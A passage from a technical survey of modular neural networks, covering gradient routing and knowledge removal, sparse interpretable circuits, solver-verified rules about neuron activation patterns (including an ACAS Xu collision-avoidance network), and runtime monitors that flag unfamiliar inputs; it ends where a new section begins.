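The sample loss is low when one block clearly leads. On its own, it would allow the routing to collapse, because a block that responds slightly more strongly wins more inputs, learns more from them and wins still more, until it handles everything. The balance loss prevents this because it is lowest when all blocks win equally often. Class labels affect only the classification error L_task. Rossigneux and Haroun set α to 0.1 and the temperature τ to 1. The temperature controls how sharply q favours the leading block.

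In the four-neuron layer, H1 and H2 form one block, and H3 and H4 form the other. Class A gives the first block an energy of 1.41 and the second 0, class B gives both an energy of 1, and class C gives them 0 and 1.41. If the first block wins for B, only H2 stays on, and A and B both score 1. If the second block wins, only H3 stays on, and B scores 2 while C scores 1. The classification error is therefore lower when the second block wins, so B and C come to share a module even though the routing losses contain no class labels.

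The main experiment used a small image network with three hidden fully connected layers of 512 neurons, trained on 100 ImageNet classes. With four blocks in the second of these layers, accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 58.8% for ordinary training. The mutual information between the class and the winning block rose from 0.04 to 0.65, where 0 means the block gives no information about the class and 1.39 is the maximum for four blocks. Classes from the same broad group, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a block about three times as often as expected by chance.

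In the basic version, each block is a separate quarter of the layer, so module size and overlap are fixed in advance. The main results come from a version whose blocks have soft edges and compete for a fixed total width. All other layers are shared. The method has no router or mask generator to train, and every network in the main experiment was trained for 150 rounds.

The balance loss made all four blocks win about equally often, and with 16 blocks, usage was as even as if 15.5 blocks had been used equally. The researchers also trained a learned router, as in a mixture of experts. It matched their method with four blocks, but with 16 it reached 51.0% accuracy, while their method reached 56.8%.

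Accuracy also depends on which layer is divided. In single runs, dividing the first hidden layer lowered accuracy from 58.80% to 57.16% (the paper's text gives a larger drop, 3.04 points), while dividing the second or third raised it slightly. Rossigneux and Haroun conclude that features in the first hidden layer are still too general to divide.

The ablation results are weaker evidence of modules than the mutual information is. Removing a block from the second hidden layer lowered accuracy by 22.4 points on the classes that mostly used it and by 11.4 points on the others, a gap of 11.0. The same test on an ordinary network, divided into four arbitrary blocks, gave a gap of 10.6. Competition made a clearer difference in the third hidden layer, where the gap was 18.2 with it and 6.8 without. The comparison isn't exact, because the ordinary network normally runs all its blocks at once.

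Rossigneux and Haroun also trained networks with the routing losses but with all blocks on. The blocks still came to favour particular classes, but they did not work reliably alone. Networks trained with one block at a time, in turn, did worse when all their blocks ran together. With both the second and third hidden layers divided, accuracy fell from 59.4% to 36.2%, so an engineer can't freely add blocks back.

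### Choosing which weights learn from which data

In language models, researchers have more often tried to separate subjects or languages than classes. During training, each weight changes according to its gradient, which measures how the error would respond to a small change in that weight. Gradient routing, the method that Cloud and colleagues compared with DEMix, lets the user choose which parts of the network receive gradients from which examples. In Python, it takes one line per layer:

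```
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
```

Here `act` is the layer's output, and `detach()` keeps its value but blocks the gradient. The mask therefore stops an example from changing the network through the masked neurons, without affecting what the network computes on that example.

In one test, the researchers trained a network to compress images of digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and 5–9 to the other 16, and penalized large values. A second decoder that received only the last 16 numbers could reconstruct 5–9 but gave nearly the same output for every image of 0–4. An ordinary network trained on only one group of digits can reconstruct the other group well, so this separation doesn't arise by itself.

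For the forest stories, Cloud and colleagues added extra neurons to the language model, routed selected words from the labelled stories to them, and deleted the neurons after training. With incomplete labels, this removed more of the model's ability on forest stories than leaving the labelled stories out of training. They attribute this to an effect they call absorption, in which the extra neurons learn features that also help with unlabelled forest stories. Because these neurons stay on for every story, they reduce the error on unlabelled ones too, so training does less to teach the rest of the network the same features. DEMix lacks this effect because its forest expert is off when the model processes an unlabelled story.

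The separation made the model worse at other stories, and the effect grew as the researchers routed more data. They also trained a model with 700 million parameters and routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss on texts about hazardous biology by 1.69 and the loss on general text by 1.94. A selective difference appeared only after the researchers briefly trained the model on general text and then retrained it on two of the biology texts. The loss was then still 0.18 higher on hazardous biology and 0.03 higher on general text. The neurons evidently carried much more than virology, although the rest of the network could quickly take over the general part.

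Gradient routing can also be combined with experts. Cloud and colleagues trained a simulated agent on a five-by-five grid with two kinds of target, diamonds and ghosts, to go only to diamonds. Only some attempts were labelled with the target the agent had reached, and in those attempts only the expert for that target learned. When the researchers used the diamond expert alone, labelling 5% of attempts was enough to match other methods that had six times as many labelled.

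Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the method to reduce the damage to general ability. They block the gradients of weights instead of activations, because a blocked activation also disturbs the gradients of earlier layers and doesn't protect the weights that read it. Their training rules depend on the label:

| Text | Designated part during processing | Weights that learn |
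|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject to remove | On | Only the designated part |
| Labelled as text to keep | Off | Only the rest |
| Unlabelled | On | All |

The second rule trains the rest of the model to work without the designated part. In a model with 64 million parameters trained on English and Spanish stories, the designated part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer. When some of the Spanish text was unlabelled, deleting this part removed more of the model's Spanish than filtering the labelled Spanish text out of the training data. Deletion harmed the model's English somewhat more than filtering did, but less than the original gradient routing did. As model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters, less of what the models learned from unlabelled Spanish text reached the weights outside the designated part.

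Shilov and colleagues also removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The method needed 6% more computation to reach the same performance on general text. To test whether the knowledge was gone, they retrained the model on biology. It needed 92 million tokens to return to the original level, as many as a model trained without articles on biology and neighbouring subjects. A model treated with RMU, which suppresses knowledge after training, needed only 13 million. This is good evidence that little of the biology remained elsewhere in the weights, though these models are very small by current standards.

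### A shared module alongside the specialised ones

CORTEX, the method of Meng and colleagues, learns which weights to share. It divides each weight matrix into groups, such as the weights of one attention head, and gives each group a share in one general module and in one specialised module per subject. The shares of each group add up to 1. Training adjusts them to favour the modules with the highest scores:

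```
general module    = average cos(gradient, gradient') over all pairs of subjects
module for k      = (size of k's gradient / total size for all subjects)
                    − average cos(k's gradient, gradient of another subject)
```

If training on texts from every subject would change a group of weights in similar directions, the group moves towards the general module. If legal texts, for example, would change the group strongly and in a different direction from other texts, it moves towards the law module. A group that belongs entirely to the law module learns only from legal texts, but it still helps process every input, so the model needs no router. Each training text needs a subject label.

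The researchers tested a model with 160 million parameters on six artificial tasks, such as copying, reversing and adding. They also trained two existing models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on six kinds of text, including code, law and biomedicine. Each Qwen model had a lower prediction error than the best alternative on five of the six kinds of text. The alternatives included mixtures of experts, which also took longer per training step. Without the general module, the smallest model gave exactly the right answer 95.6% of the time instead of 97.6%, and its specialised modules were less selective.

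To test selectivity, Meng and colleagues removed each specialised module and measured how much the loss rose on its own subject and on the others. For comparison, they did the same in models with random, fixed shares.

| Model | Loss before removal | Increase, own subject | Increase, other subjects | Increase, own subject (random shares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 0.073 | 0.190 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
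| Qwen3-8B | 1.730 | 0.156 | 0.011 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.479 | 0.166 | 0.006 | 0.030 |

The damage is selective at every size, but it is modest in the Qwen models. A 0.156 increase in loss raises perplexity by about 17%. Even without a subject's module, CORTEX's version of Qwen3-8B had, on average, a slightly lower loss on that subject than the intact model with random shares (1.918). Most of what the model needs for legal text must therefore lie outside the law module, so an engineer could not extract that module and use it alone.

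### Sparse weights without assigned modules

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models on Python code without deciding in advance what to separate. They forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest entries in every weight matrix after each training step, starting with all the weights and gradually keeping fewer. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other neurons, which discourages superposition.

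They then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to remove as many neurons and channels as possible while keeping the loss at a chosen level. Removed parts output their average value instead of zero. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall prediction error. Each circuit could perform its task with the rest of the model removed, and deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance.

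These two tests show that the circuit is necessary and sufficient for its task, but they don't show what else depends on the same neurons. In the circuit for quotation marks, two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that a weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. It reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

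Such models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt they will ever match the most capable models. For a fixed number of weights, making a model sparser produces smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. As an alternative, they trained sparse models together with layers that translate between the sparse models' activations and those of an existing ordinary model. The results so far are preliminary.

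The circuits are detailed enough to predict mistakes. In one model, an attention head estimates how deeply a Python list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a longer list would dilute the average, and the model did choose the wrong closing brackets on long lists. The circuit for quotation marks contains a neuron that is positive after a double opening quotation mark and negative after a single one. An engineer could write an assertion about this neuron but would first have to check it on other code, because some neurons in these circuits also respond to unrelated text.

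## Deriving and proving assertions about neurons

An engineer can write an assertion about the quotation-mark neuron because she knows what its sign means. She rarely knows this about other neurons, so Gopinath and colleagues derive assertions from patterns of activity without interpreting individual neurons. Their 2019 method finds combinations of on and off neurons that seem to lead to the same output every time. It then uses a solver, a program that searches for a proof or a counterexample, to check whether they always do. The researchers assume that much of a ReLU network's logic, and perhaps all of it, lies in which neurons are on.

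### Layer properties and their support

A layer property is a rule of the form

```
for every input x:   σ(F_l(x))  ⇒  P(F(x))
```

Here F(x) is the network's output, F_l(x) is the list of activations in layer l, σ is a condition on those activations, and P is a property of the output. The arrow means that P holds whenever σ does. In the terms of Meyer's contracts, σ is the precondition and P is the postcondition.

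A layer property applies only to inputs that satisfy σ, so it can be true but useless if few inputs do. Gopinath and colleagues measure how often a property applies by its support, which is the share of inputs that satisfy σ. In practice, they count such inputs in a dataset.

For the four-neuron network from the first section, let P be "y1 is greater than y2", so that a tie doesn't count as class 1. Two rules follow directly from the weights:

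- {N11 on, N12 off} ⇒ class 1. N12 is zero, so N21 = ReLU(0.5·N11) and N22 = ReLU(−0.5·N11). N11 is positive, so N21 is positive and N22 is zero. Then y1 = N21 is positive and y2 = −N21 is negative.
- {N21 on, N22 off} ⇒ class 1. Again, y1 = N21 is positive and y2 = −N21 is negative.

Gopinath and colleagues illustrate their method with five inputs:

| Input | N11, N12 | N21, N22 | Class | First-layer rule applies | Second-layer rule applies |
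|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on, off | on, off | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| (1, 0) | on, on | on, off | 1 | No | Yes |
| (0, 1) | off, on | off, on | 2 | No | No |
| (4, 3) | on, on | off, on | 2 | No | No |
| (1, −1) | on, off | on, off | 1 | Yes | Yes |

The first-layer rule covers two of the five inputs, and the second-layer rule covers all three inputs of class 1. But the second-layer rule is less informative than its support suggests. It almost restates the prediction, because in this network y1 exceeds y2 exactly when N21 is on. Gopinath and colleagues warn that rules from layers too close to the output are uninteresting for this reason.

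### Convex regions and unions of them

A set of inputs is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside the set. The first-layer rule covers a convex set. N11 is on when x1 − x2 > 0, and N12 is off when x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Each condition divides the plane along a straight line, and the inputs that satisfy both fill a quarter of the plane.

The same reasoning works for deeper neurons if the pattern also states the status of every neuron that feeds into them. These statuses determine whether each earlier neuron passes on its sum or zero, so every neuron's sum is a linear formula in the inputs. Each "on" or "off" then adds one linear inequality, and together these inequalities define a convex region. Gopinath and colleagues call rules with such patterns "input properties".

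A layer property doesn't constrain the neurons in earlier layers. Several patterns in those layers may produce the same pattern in layer l, each through different linear formulas, so a layer property covers a union of convex regions. For example, N21 and N22 are both off at (1, 0.5) and (−1, 0), and both scores are zero. But N22 is on at the midpoint, (0, 0.25), so the inputs for which both neurons are off don't form a convex set.

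This lets a layer property group inputs that look different but that the network treats alike, such as two styles of handwriting. Gopinath and colleagues derived input and layer properties for a small digit recogniser with ten layers of ten neurons. Half of the 22 input properties each covered at most 19 of the 60,000 training images, while the layer properties each covered between 3,075 and 5,333.

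### Relaxing the pattern of one input

Their first algorithm starts from one input and its activation signature, the complete list of which neurons are on and off. For (1, −1), the signature is N11 on, N12 off, N21 on and N22 off. The algorithm then removes as many conditions as it can:

1. Check the whole signature. The solver confirms that every input with this signature belongs to class 1. If it had found a counterexample, the algorithm would have added "y1 is greater than y2" as another condition and stopped. The region would still be convex, because the scores are linear functions of the inputs when every neuron's status is known.
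2. Drop whole layers, starting with the last. Without the conditions on the second layer, {N11 on, N12 off} still guarantees class 1. Without the first layer as well, no conditions remain, and any input of class 2 is a counterexample. The algorithm therefore restores the first layer.
3. Drop single neurons from the restored layer. {N11 on} alone fails on (4, 3), which belongs to class 2. {N12 off} alone fails on (−1, 0), where every neuron is off and the scores tie. Both conditions have to stay.

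The result is the first-layer rule, which is minimal because dropping either condition would make it false. The number of solver calls is at most the number of layers plus the number of neurons in the largest layer, whereas testing every possible pattern would take exponentially many calls.

The algorithm still depends heavily on the input it starts from. For one image of a 9, it produced a rule that constrained all 100 neurons of the digit recogniser and covered only that image.

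### Learning rules from many inputs

The second algorithm uses the solver only at the end. It runs the network on a dataset, records which neurons in one layer are on for each input, and trains a decision tree to predict the output from these records. Each branch point in the tree tests whether one neuron is on, and each path ends in a group of inputs. If all the inputs in a group have the same output, the test results along the path form a candidate rule. The algorithm sorts these rules by support and passes them to the solver.

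A tree for the first layer of the example network might split on N12 first. N12 is off for (0, −1) and (1, −1), which both belong to class 1, so the tree yields the candidate {N12 off} ⇒ class 1. This rule fits all five inputs but is false because of the tie at (−1, 0). After such a counterexample, the algorithm looks for other neurons in the layer that have the same status for all the supporting inputs, and adds their statuses to the condition. N11 is on for both inputs, so the candidate becomes {N11 on, N12 off} ⇒ class 1, which the solver can prove. If this rule had also failed, the algorithm would have tried the layer's complete pattern for a single input before giving up.

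The tree finds no first-layer rule for (1, 0) and (4, 3) because N11 and N12 are on for both inputs, yet the inputs belong to different classes. The inputs differ in the value of N12, which is 1 for the first and 7 for the second, but an on/off pattern doesn't include this value.

### How a solver proves a rule

To prove a rule, a solver searches for an input that satisfies σ but not P. If it shows that none exists, the rule holds for every input, including those not in a dataset. If it finds such a counterexample, the engineer learns where the rule fails and sometimes finds a weakness in the network. Several counterexamples from the digit recogniser closely resembled images that the network classified differently.

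Each ReLU neuron gives the solver two cases to consider, active and inactive. If every neuron's case is known, only linear conditions remain, and computers can solve these quickly. But as *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) points out, n neurons can have up to 2^n combinations of cases. For 300 neurons, that is about 10^90.

Solvers avoid most of these cases by calculating limits for each neuron. If a neuron's sum can't be positive for any input under consideration, the neuron must be off and the solver doesn't have to split the problem. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning program, α,β-CROWN, which combines such limits with a search through the remaining cases. A rule's conditions also reduce the number of cases, because they determine in advance whether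 some neurons are on or off.

No method is likely to make all such proofs fast. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) showed that checking rules about a ReLU network's inputs and outputs is co-NP-complete. Someone with the right information about a counterexample can confirm it quickly, but no known algorithm always finds one or rules one out quickly. Wurm also showed that checking whether a set of rules is free of contradictions, or whether it determines the output for every input, is at least as hard.

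For large networks, Gopinath and colleagues therefore accept a weaker test. They estimate from examples how often P holds when σ does, and keep the rule if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

### Rules for a collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid other aircraft. One implementation uses 45 neural networks, which receive the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft, among other data. Each network scores five possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Gopinath and colleagues used 384,221 inputs to study one of these networks, which has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. It took 4.5 minutes to learn rules for all the layers.

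One rule in the fifth layer covered 109,417 inputs for which the network advised "clear of conflict". The tree for the same layer produced 776 rules for "weak left", which together covered 3,742 inputs, and the largest covered 120. A short list of on and off neurons in this layer doesn't capture the logic for "weak left", though that logic may be simple in some other form.

Later work on "weak left" points the same way. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, proposed using activation patterns as specifications because the usual alternative, a small neighbourhood around a known input, rarely includes new test inputs. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, then measured how much of the "weak left" region a solver could verify for one kind of head-on encounter:

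| Specification | Share of the region |
|---|---|
| Neighbourhoods of three inputs | 4.23% |
| Pattern shared by the same three inputs | 10.61% |
| Pattern learned from the whole region | 26.36% |
| The same pattern without unnecessary neurons | 32.43% |

The last row uses a procedure similar to the relaxation algorithm, which drops a neuron only if the solver can still prove the rule without it. Patterns cover far more of the region than neighbourhoods do, but even the best pattern leaves two thirds of it uncovered. Geng and colleagues also estimated minimal patterns for VGG-19, a much larger image network, but proving them remains impractical.

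Rules can also help people understand the network. Gopinath and colleagues took one input covered by a second-layer rule for "clear of conflict" and fixed the distance and the two angles. They then used a solver to show that the speeds of the two aircraft made no difference. Specialists confirmed that this was a valid property of the network, and one they had not known.

### Using a rule as an interface

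A rule about a middle layer can split a long proof into two shorter ones. Suppose an engineer wants to show that every input in a region A leads to an advisory B:

```
A ⇒ σ      proved on the layers up to l
σ ⇒ B      proved on the layers after l
A ⇒ B      follows from the other two
```

The condition σ is the postcondition of the early layers and the precondition of the late ones. If an engineer changes only the late layers, she has to repeat only the proof for those layers. She can also reuse that proof for any other region whose inputs satisfy σ.

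Gopinath and colleagues tried this on three properties of the ACAS Xu network, all with the advisory "clear of conflict". The first property covers distant, slow intruders when the aircraft itself is flying fast. Proving it directly with the solver Reluplex took about 31 minutes. The large fifth-layer rule covered all 195 training inputs in the region, but the solver could prove that the rule implied the advisory only after the researchers constrained 48 neurons. That proof took five minutes. Proving that every input in the region satisfies the stronger rule took another two, for a total of seven.

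The saving does not include the time spent learning the rule or on earlier attempts to prove it. The interface is also wide, since it fixes the status of 48 out of 50 neurons. But the proof establishes, surprisingly, that all 48 keep the same status for every input in the region. The researchers report a support of 109,417 inputs for the original rule, not for the stronger one they proved, so this figure does not show how many inputs the proof covers.

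The other two properties were harder, and the fifth-layer rule covered only part of their regions:

| | Second property | Third property |
|---|---|---|
| Direct proof with Reluplex | Not finished after 12 hours | About 5 hours |
| Training inputs covered by the rule | 5,276 of 7,618 (69%) | 256 of 441 (58%) |
| Time for the part based on the rule | 1 hour | 6 minutes |
| Longest check on the rest | 2 hours 10 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes |

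For these properties, the researchers listed the patterns that training inputs satisfying the rule produced in the first five layers, and proved the advisory separately for each pattern within the region. They then found boxes inside the regions covered by these patterns, divided the rest of A into pieces, and checked the pieces directly. The rule helped to divide the work but did not serve as an interface, because the researchers did not prove A ⇒ σ and σ ⇒ B. The checks ran in parallel, so the table doesn't show how much computation this approach saved.

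The absolute times are out of date. The 2025 competition included ACAS Xu networks as a benchmark and limited the combined time for all checks in a benchmark to six hours. A current solver may not need to split proofs for a network this small, though splitting could still help with larger ones.

### Skipping the remaining layers

A rule that predicts the output from a middle layer also makes the later layers unnecessary for the inputs it covers. Gopinath and colleagues call this use of rules distillation, and used it to speed up a digit recogniser with eight hidden layers. They learned rules from the 4,608 neurons of an early layer and kept those that were at least 98% accurate on 5,000 validation images. The program returned a rule's class when an image satisfied that rule, and ran the rest of the network otherwise.

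This cut the running time by 22% and lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%. The error rate therefore rose from 0.57% to 0.97%, an increase of about 70%. Proved rules would not have lowered accuracy, because they would always agree with the full network. The researchers didn't attempt proofs here because of the computation required.

For many digits in the experiment, the on/off pattern of an early layer already contains enough information to predict the class. But the later layers may not use the same neurons as the decision tree, since the tree can pick up any correlation in the activations.

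### Rules with numeric thresholds

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turns the second algorithm into a tool that anyone can run from the command line. The tool can also apply its rules while a network is in use and help engineers repair faults. The rules can now compare each neuron's value with any number, instead of only checking whether the neuron is on.

In the example network, this solves the problem of (1, 0) and (4, 3). The rule {N11 ≥ 1, N12 ≤ 2} ⇒ class 1 covers all three inputs of class 1 using only the first layer. It holds for every input. When its conditions are met, N21 is at least 0.5·1 − 0.2·2 = 0.1, so it is on, and the sum for N22 is at most −0.5·1 + 0.1·2 = −0.3, so N22 is off.

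The tool can learn rules for several postconditions, including "the network predicts class c", "the prediction is correct" and "the prediction is wrong". It evaluates the rules on new data by precision and recall. Precision is the share of inputs covered by the rule that have the stated property. Recall is the share of inputs with the property that the rule covers. Precision on the training data is always 100%, because the tool keeps only rules that have no exceptions in that data.

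Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate it on a digit recogniser that ends in a layer of 32 neurons and a layer of ten:

| Rule | Layer | Training images covered | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified as 2 | 32 neurons, on/off | 917 | 94.66% | 18.44% |
| Correctly classified as 5 | 10 neurons, thresholds | 4,332 | 100% | 78.18% |
| Misclassified | 32 neurons, thresholds | 54 | 80% | 30% |

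The rule for 5, which looks best, comes from the last layer, whose ten values are presumably the scores for the ten digits. It requires the score for 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and caps every other score except the one for 9 at a lower value, so it mostly restates that 5 has the highest score. The rule for 2 is more informative about the network's internal logic because it uses the previous layer, but it covers less than a fifth of the 2s.

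### What the tool proves

The solver proved the rule for 5 in 15 seconds. For the rule for 2, it ruled out confusion with the digits 4 to 9 but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3. The whole attempt took 20 minutes. A partial result like this can still be useful to an engineer who cares about one particular confusion.

But these proofs cover less than the rules do. The tool collects the training inputs that satisfy a rule and records the lowest and highest value of every pixel and every neuron in the layer. These values define two boxes, one for the inputs and one for the activations. The solver then searches for a counterexample in up to three stages:

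1. The input and the activations may take any values inside their boxes.
2. If the solver finds a counterexample or runs out of time, the activations must equal those of one supporting input, while the pixels may still vary within their box.
3. If this fails too, the pixels must also equal those of that input.

The third stage always succeeds, because it only confirms what the network does on a single known image. So when the tool reports that it has proved a rule, that rule may cover a large region or only one point, depending on the stage.

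Even passing the first stage doesn't prove the rule for every input that satisfies σ. In the example network, the inputs (0, −1) and (1, −1) support {N11 on, N12 off} ⇒ class 1. The box around them lets x1 vary from 0 to 1 but holds x2 at −1, so the check covers only a line segment. The rule applies to a quarter of the plane, including (0, −5).

For example, if the ten values are the scores, an image with a score of 2,300 for 5 and 2,500 for 9 could satisfy every condition in the proved rule for 5, and the network would predict 9. Perhaps no image produces these scores, but a search restricted to boxes around the training images can't establish that.

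Some properties are also hard to prove because nobody can state them for unseen inputs. Gopinath and colleagues applied the tool to a network that predicts the noise of an aerofoil, and learned a rule for when the network's error stays below 0.192. A solver can't check this rule for new inputs because their true noise levels are unknown. The researchers instead proposed checking that the output stays near the range seen in the supporting examples, but a network could pass this check and still be wrong.

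### Overfitting in CLIP

The most ambitious test used CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. Gopinath and colleagues had it classify photographs as cars or trucks and looked for a rule that would identify its mistakes. CLIP classified 98.12% of 5,173 images correctly. The researchers selected 400 correctly classified images and 97 misclassified ones, and for each image they recorded 263,168 activation values from a layer in the middle of the image encoder.

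| Rule | Training precision | Training recall | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP is wrong | 100% | 43.75% | 36.36% | 8.16% |
| CLIP is right | 100% | 92.33% | 66.99% | 69.00% |

The test results don't support the paper's claim that these rules show potential for capturing the logic behind the model's behaviour. The reported percentages imply that the test set had 149 images, 49 of them misclassified, and that the rule for mistakes flagged 11 images and was right about four. Choosing images at random would have given a precision of about 33%, so four correct out of 11 is no evidence that the rule does better. The rule for correct answers had a precision of 67%, the same as the share of correctly classified images in the test set.

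The tree overfitted, meaning it learned accidents of the training images instead of a general pattern. It had only 348 training images but could choose from 263,168 activation values, over 700 times as many. If each value were a coin toss, unrelated to whether CLIP was right, the chance that a given value matched the correct labels of 18 images would be 1 in 2^18, or 1 in 262,144. About one of the 263,168 values would therefore match all 18 by luck. A real tree can fit chance patterns even more easily, because it can choose a threshold for each value and combine several conditions. The rule for mistakes used three conditions to cover 21 training images.

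A second experiment with separate rules for cars and trucks had the same problem. The rule for misclassified cars was right about one of the five test images it covered, and the rule for misclassified trucks was right about three of seven. A better test would use far more mistakes or far fewer activation values, for instance by choosing a small set of features before training the tree. Repeating the procedure with shuffled labels, as Saha and colleagues did for their learned maps, would also show how good a rule can look by chance.

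### Explanations derived from activations

*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) uses on/off patterns to speed up a different kind of proof. The method starts with one input and its predicted class, then searches for a condition on the inputs, called a logical explanation, that guarantees the same class. This condition can relate inputs to each other, as in x1 > x2, while many earlier methods give only a separate range for each input.

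The procedure starts with two contradictory statements, "the input is exactly this one" and "the network predicts another class". A solver proves that they can't both be true, and a technique called Craig interpolation extracts a more general condition from the proof. This condition follows from the first statement but still contradicts the second, so the network assigns the original class to every input that satisfies it. The procedure doesn't need a dataset or a decision tree.

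An earlier version of this approach never finished on networks with more than four hidden layers, because each layer adds more neurons that could be on or off. Kolárik and colleagues reduce this work in three ways:

- Guiding. The solver first tries the statuses that the neurons have for the chosen input, but may try the others later. This can't make the explanation wrong.
- Fixing. The solver considers only those statuses. To keep the explanation correct, the method adds the conditions under which they occur.
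- A hybrid. The method finds a similar input of another class and leaves free only the neurons whose status differs between the two. It fixes the rest.

In the example network, fixing every neuron at its status for (1, −1) gives the conditions x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0, the same region as the first-layer rule. For (1, 0), the hybrid method might use (1, 0.7), which belongs to class 2. The method fixes N11 and N12, which are on for both inputs, and leaves N21 and N22 free because their status changes. The explanation therefore excludes (0, −1), where N12 is off, although that input also belongs to class 1.

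Tests of these methods used three image datasets and two medical datasets, with 100 inputs from each. The image networks had up to 14 hidden layers and the medical ones up to eight, mostly with 50 neurons per layer. Fixing all the neurons was fastest for medical data and traffic signs, but it ran out of time on deeper networks for digits and CIFAR-10. The hybrid method was usually best or second best.

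In every comparison on heart-attack networks with one to four layers, the explanation with fixed neurons covered everything the guided one did, although fixing neurons might be expected to produce narrower explanations. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that the solver can generalise more easily within a convex region, and that these regions are still large. The result may depend on the interpolation algorithm they chose, which stays fairly close to the starting input. With algorithms that generalise further, the explanations often overlapped without either including the other.

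The resulting formulas can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for the output of VeriX, a competing tool that gives a range for each input. An engineer couldn't read such a formula as she would read an assertion in a program, but other programs can turn it into pictures within seconds, for example by showing how much each pixel in an image of a digit could darken without changing the prediction.

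### Assertions at every layer

Kolárik and colleagues also tried an encoding that treats each layer as one step of a program. The solver looks for an invariant, a statement about the current layer's activations that meets three requirements. It must hold for the starting input. If it holds at one layer, it must hold at the next. At the last layer, it must imply the predicted class. For {N11 on, N12 off} ⇒ class 1, a similar chain of conditions would be:

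```
inputs:         x1 − x2 > 0   and   x1 + x2 ≤ 0
first layer:    N11 > 0       and   N12 = 0
second layer:   N21 > 0       and   N22 = 0
output:         y1 > y2
```

The assertion about each layer follows from the assertion about the previous layer and the weights between them. An engineer could therefore check one layer at a time, and if she changed the weights between two layers, she would have to redo only the proof for that step.

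The prototype builds its invariants from simple templates, such as "at layer 3, this neuron is at most some number", and tries different values for the number. On the medical data, it mostly ran out of time when neurons could be either on or off, and did much better when it fixed them at their statuses for the starting input. An invariant found this way applies to the original network only where the neurons have those statuses. The prototype ran out of time on all the image data. Kolárik and colleagues attribute this to the number of inputs (784 for a digit, compared with 13 for heart-attack risk) and to the difficulty of choosing good templates.

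## Checking assertions while the network runs

A proof can show that a network predicts class 1 whenever its neurons satisfy a certain condition, but it doesn't show whether the next input will satisfy that condition. A runtime monitor is a check that runs beside the network in use and raises an alarm when an assertion fails. Depending on the assertion, an alarm can mean one of three things:

- The input is unlike the training data.
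- The prediction is probably wrong.
- The network is doing something that the developer described in advance, such as steering left on a road that bends right.

Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs often don't coincide. A digit recogniser may correctly classify a 7 written in a style absent from its training data, and it may misclassify an ordinary-looking 4 as a 9.

### Recorded on/off patterns

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. After training, the procedure runs the training images through the network once more. For each correctly classified image, it records which neurons are on in a layer near the output, keeping a separate set of patterns for each class. In use, the monitor checks whether the current pattern is in the predicted class's set. If it isn't, the monitor warns that nothing in the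 training data supports the decision.

The monitor stores each set as a binary decision diagram, a compact structure in which the number of steps needed to look up a pattern grows at most linearly with the number of neurons. In practice, these diagrams can handle about 200 neurons. In a larger layer, the monitor covers only the neurons that most influence the class's score.

A set that contains only recorded patterns causes many warnings, so the user can also admit patterns that differ from a recorded one in a few neurons. Cheng and colleagues tested this on a digit recogniser with 40 monitored neurons. Their percentages correspond to the following counts for 10,000 validation images, of which the network misclassified 119:

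| Neurons allowed to differ | Warnings | Warnings about misclassified images | Share of all mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% |

A more tolerant monitor is more often right when it warns, but it misses most of the network's mistakes. The researchers also monitored the stop-sign class of a traffic-sign network. With three neurons allowed to differ, 54.54% of the warnings concerned misclassified images. This figure is uncertain because the percentages are consistent with a set of only 240 images, in which six of the 11 warnings concerned misclassified images.

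The four-neuron network from the first section shows how easily such a monitor becomes too tolerant. Suppose its training data are the five inputs used earlier to derive rules. In the first layer, the inputs of class 1 produce two patterns: N11 on with N12 off, and both on. The new input (−1, 0) turns both neurons off. The scores tie, so the prediction is class 1 by convention, and the monitor rightly warns that no training input of class 1 produced this pattern. But if the monitor also accepts patterns that differ in one neuron, it accepts all four possible patterns for class 1 and can never warn about a prediction of that class.

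### Recorded ranges

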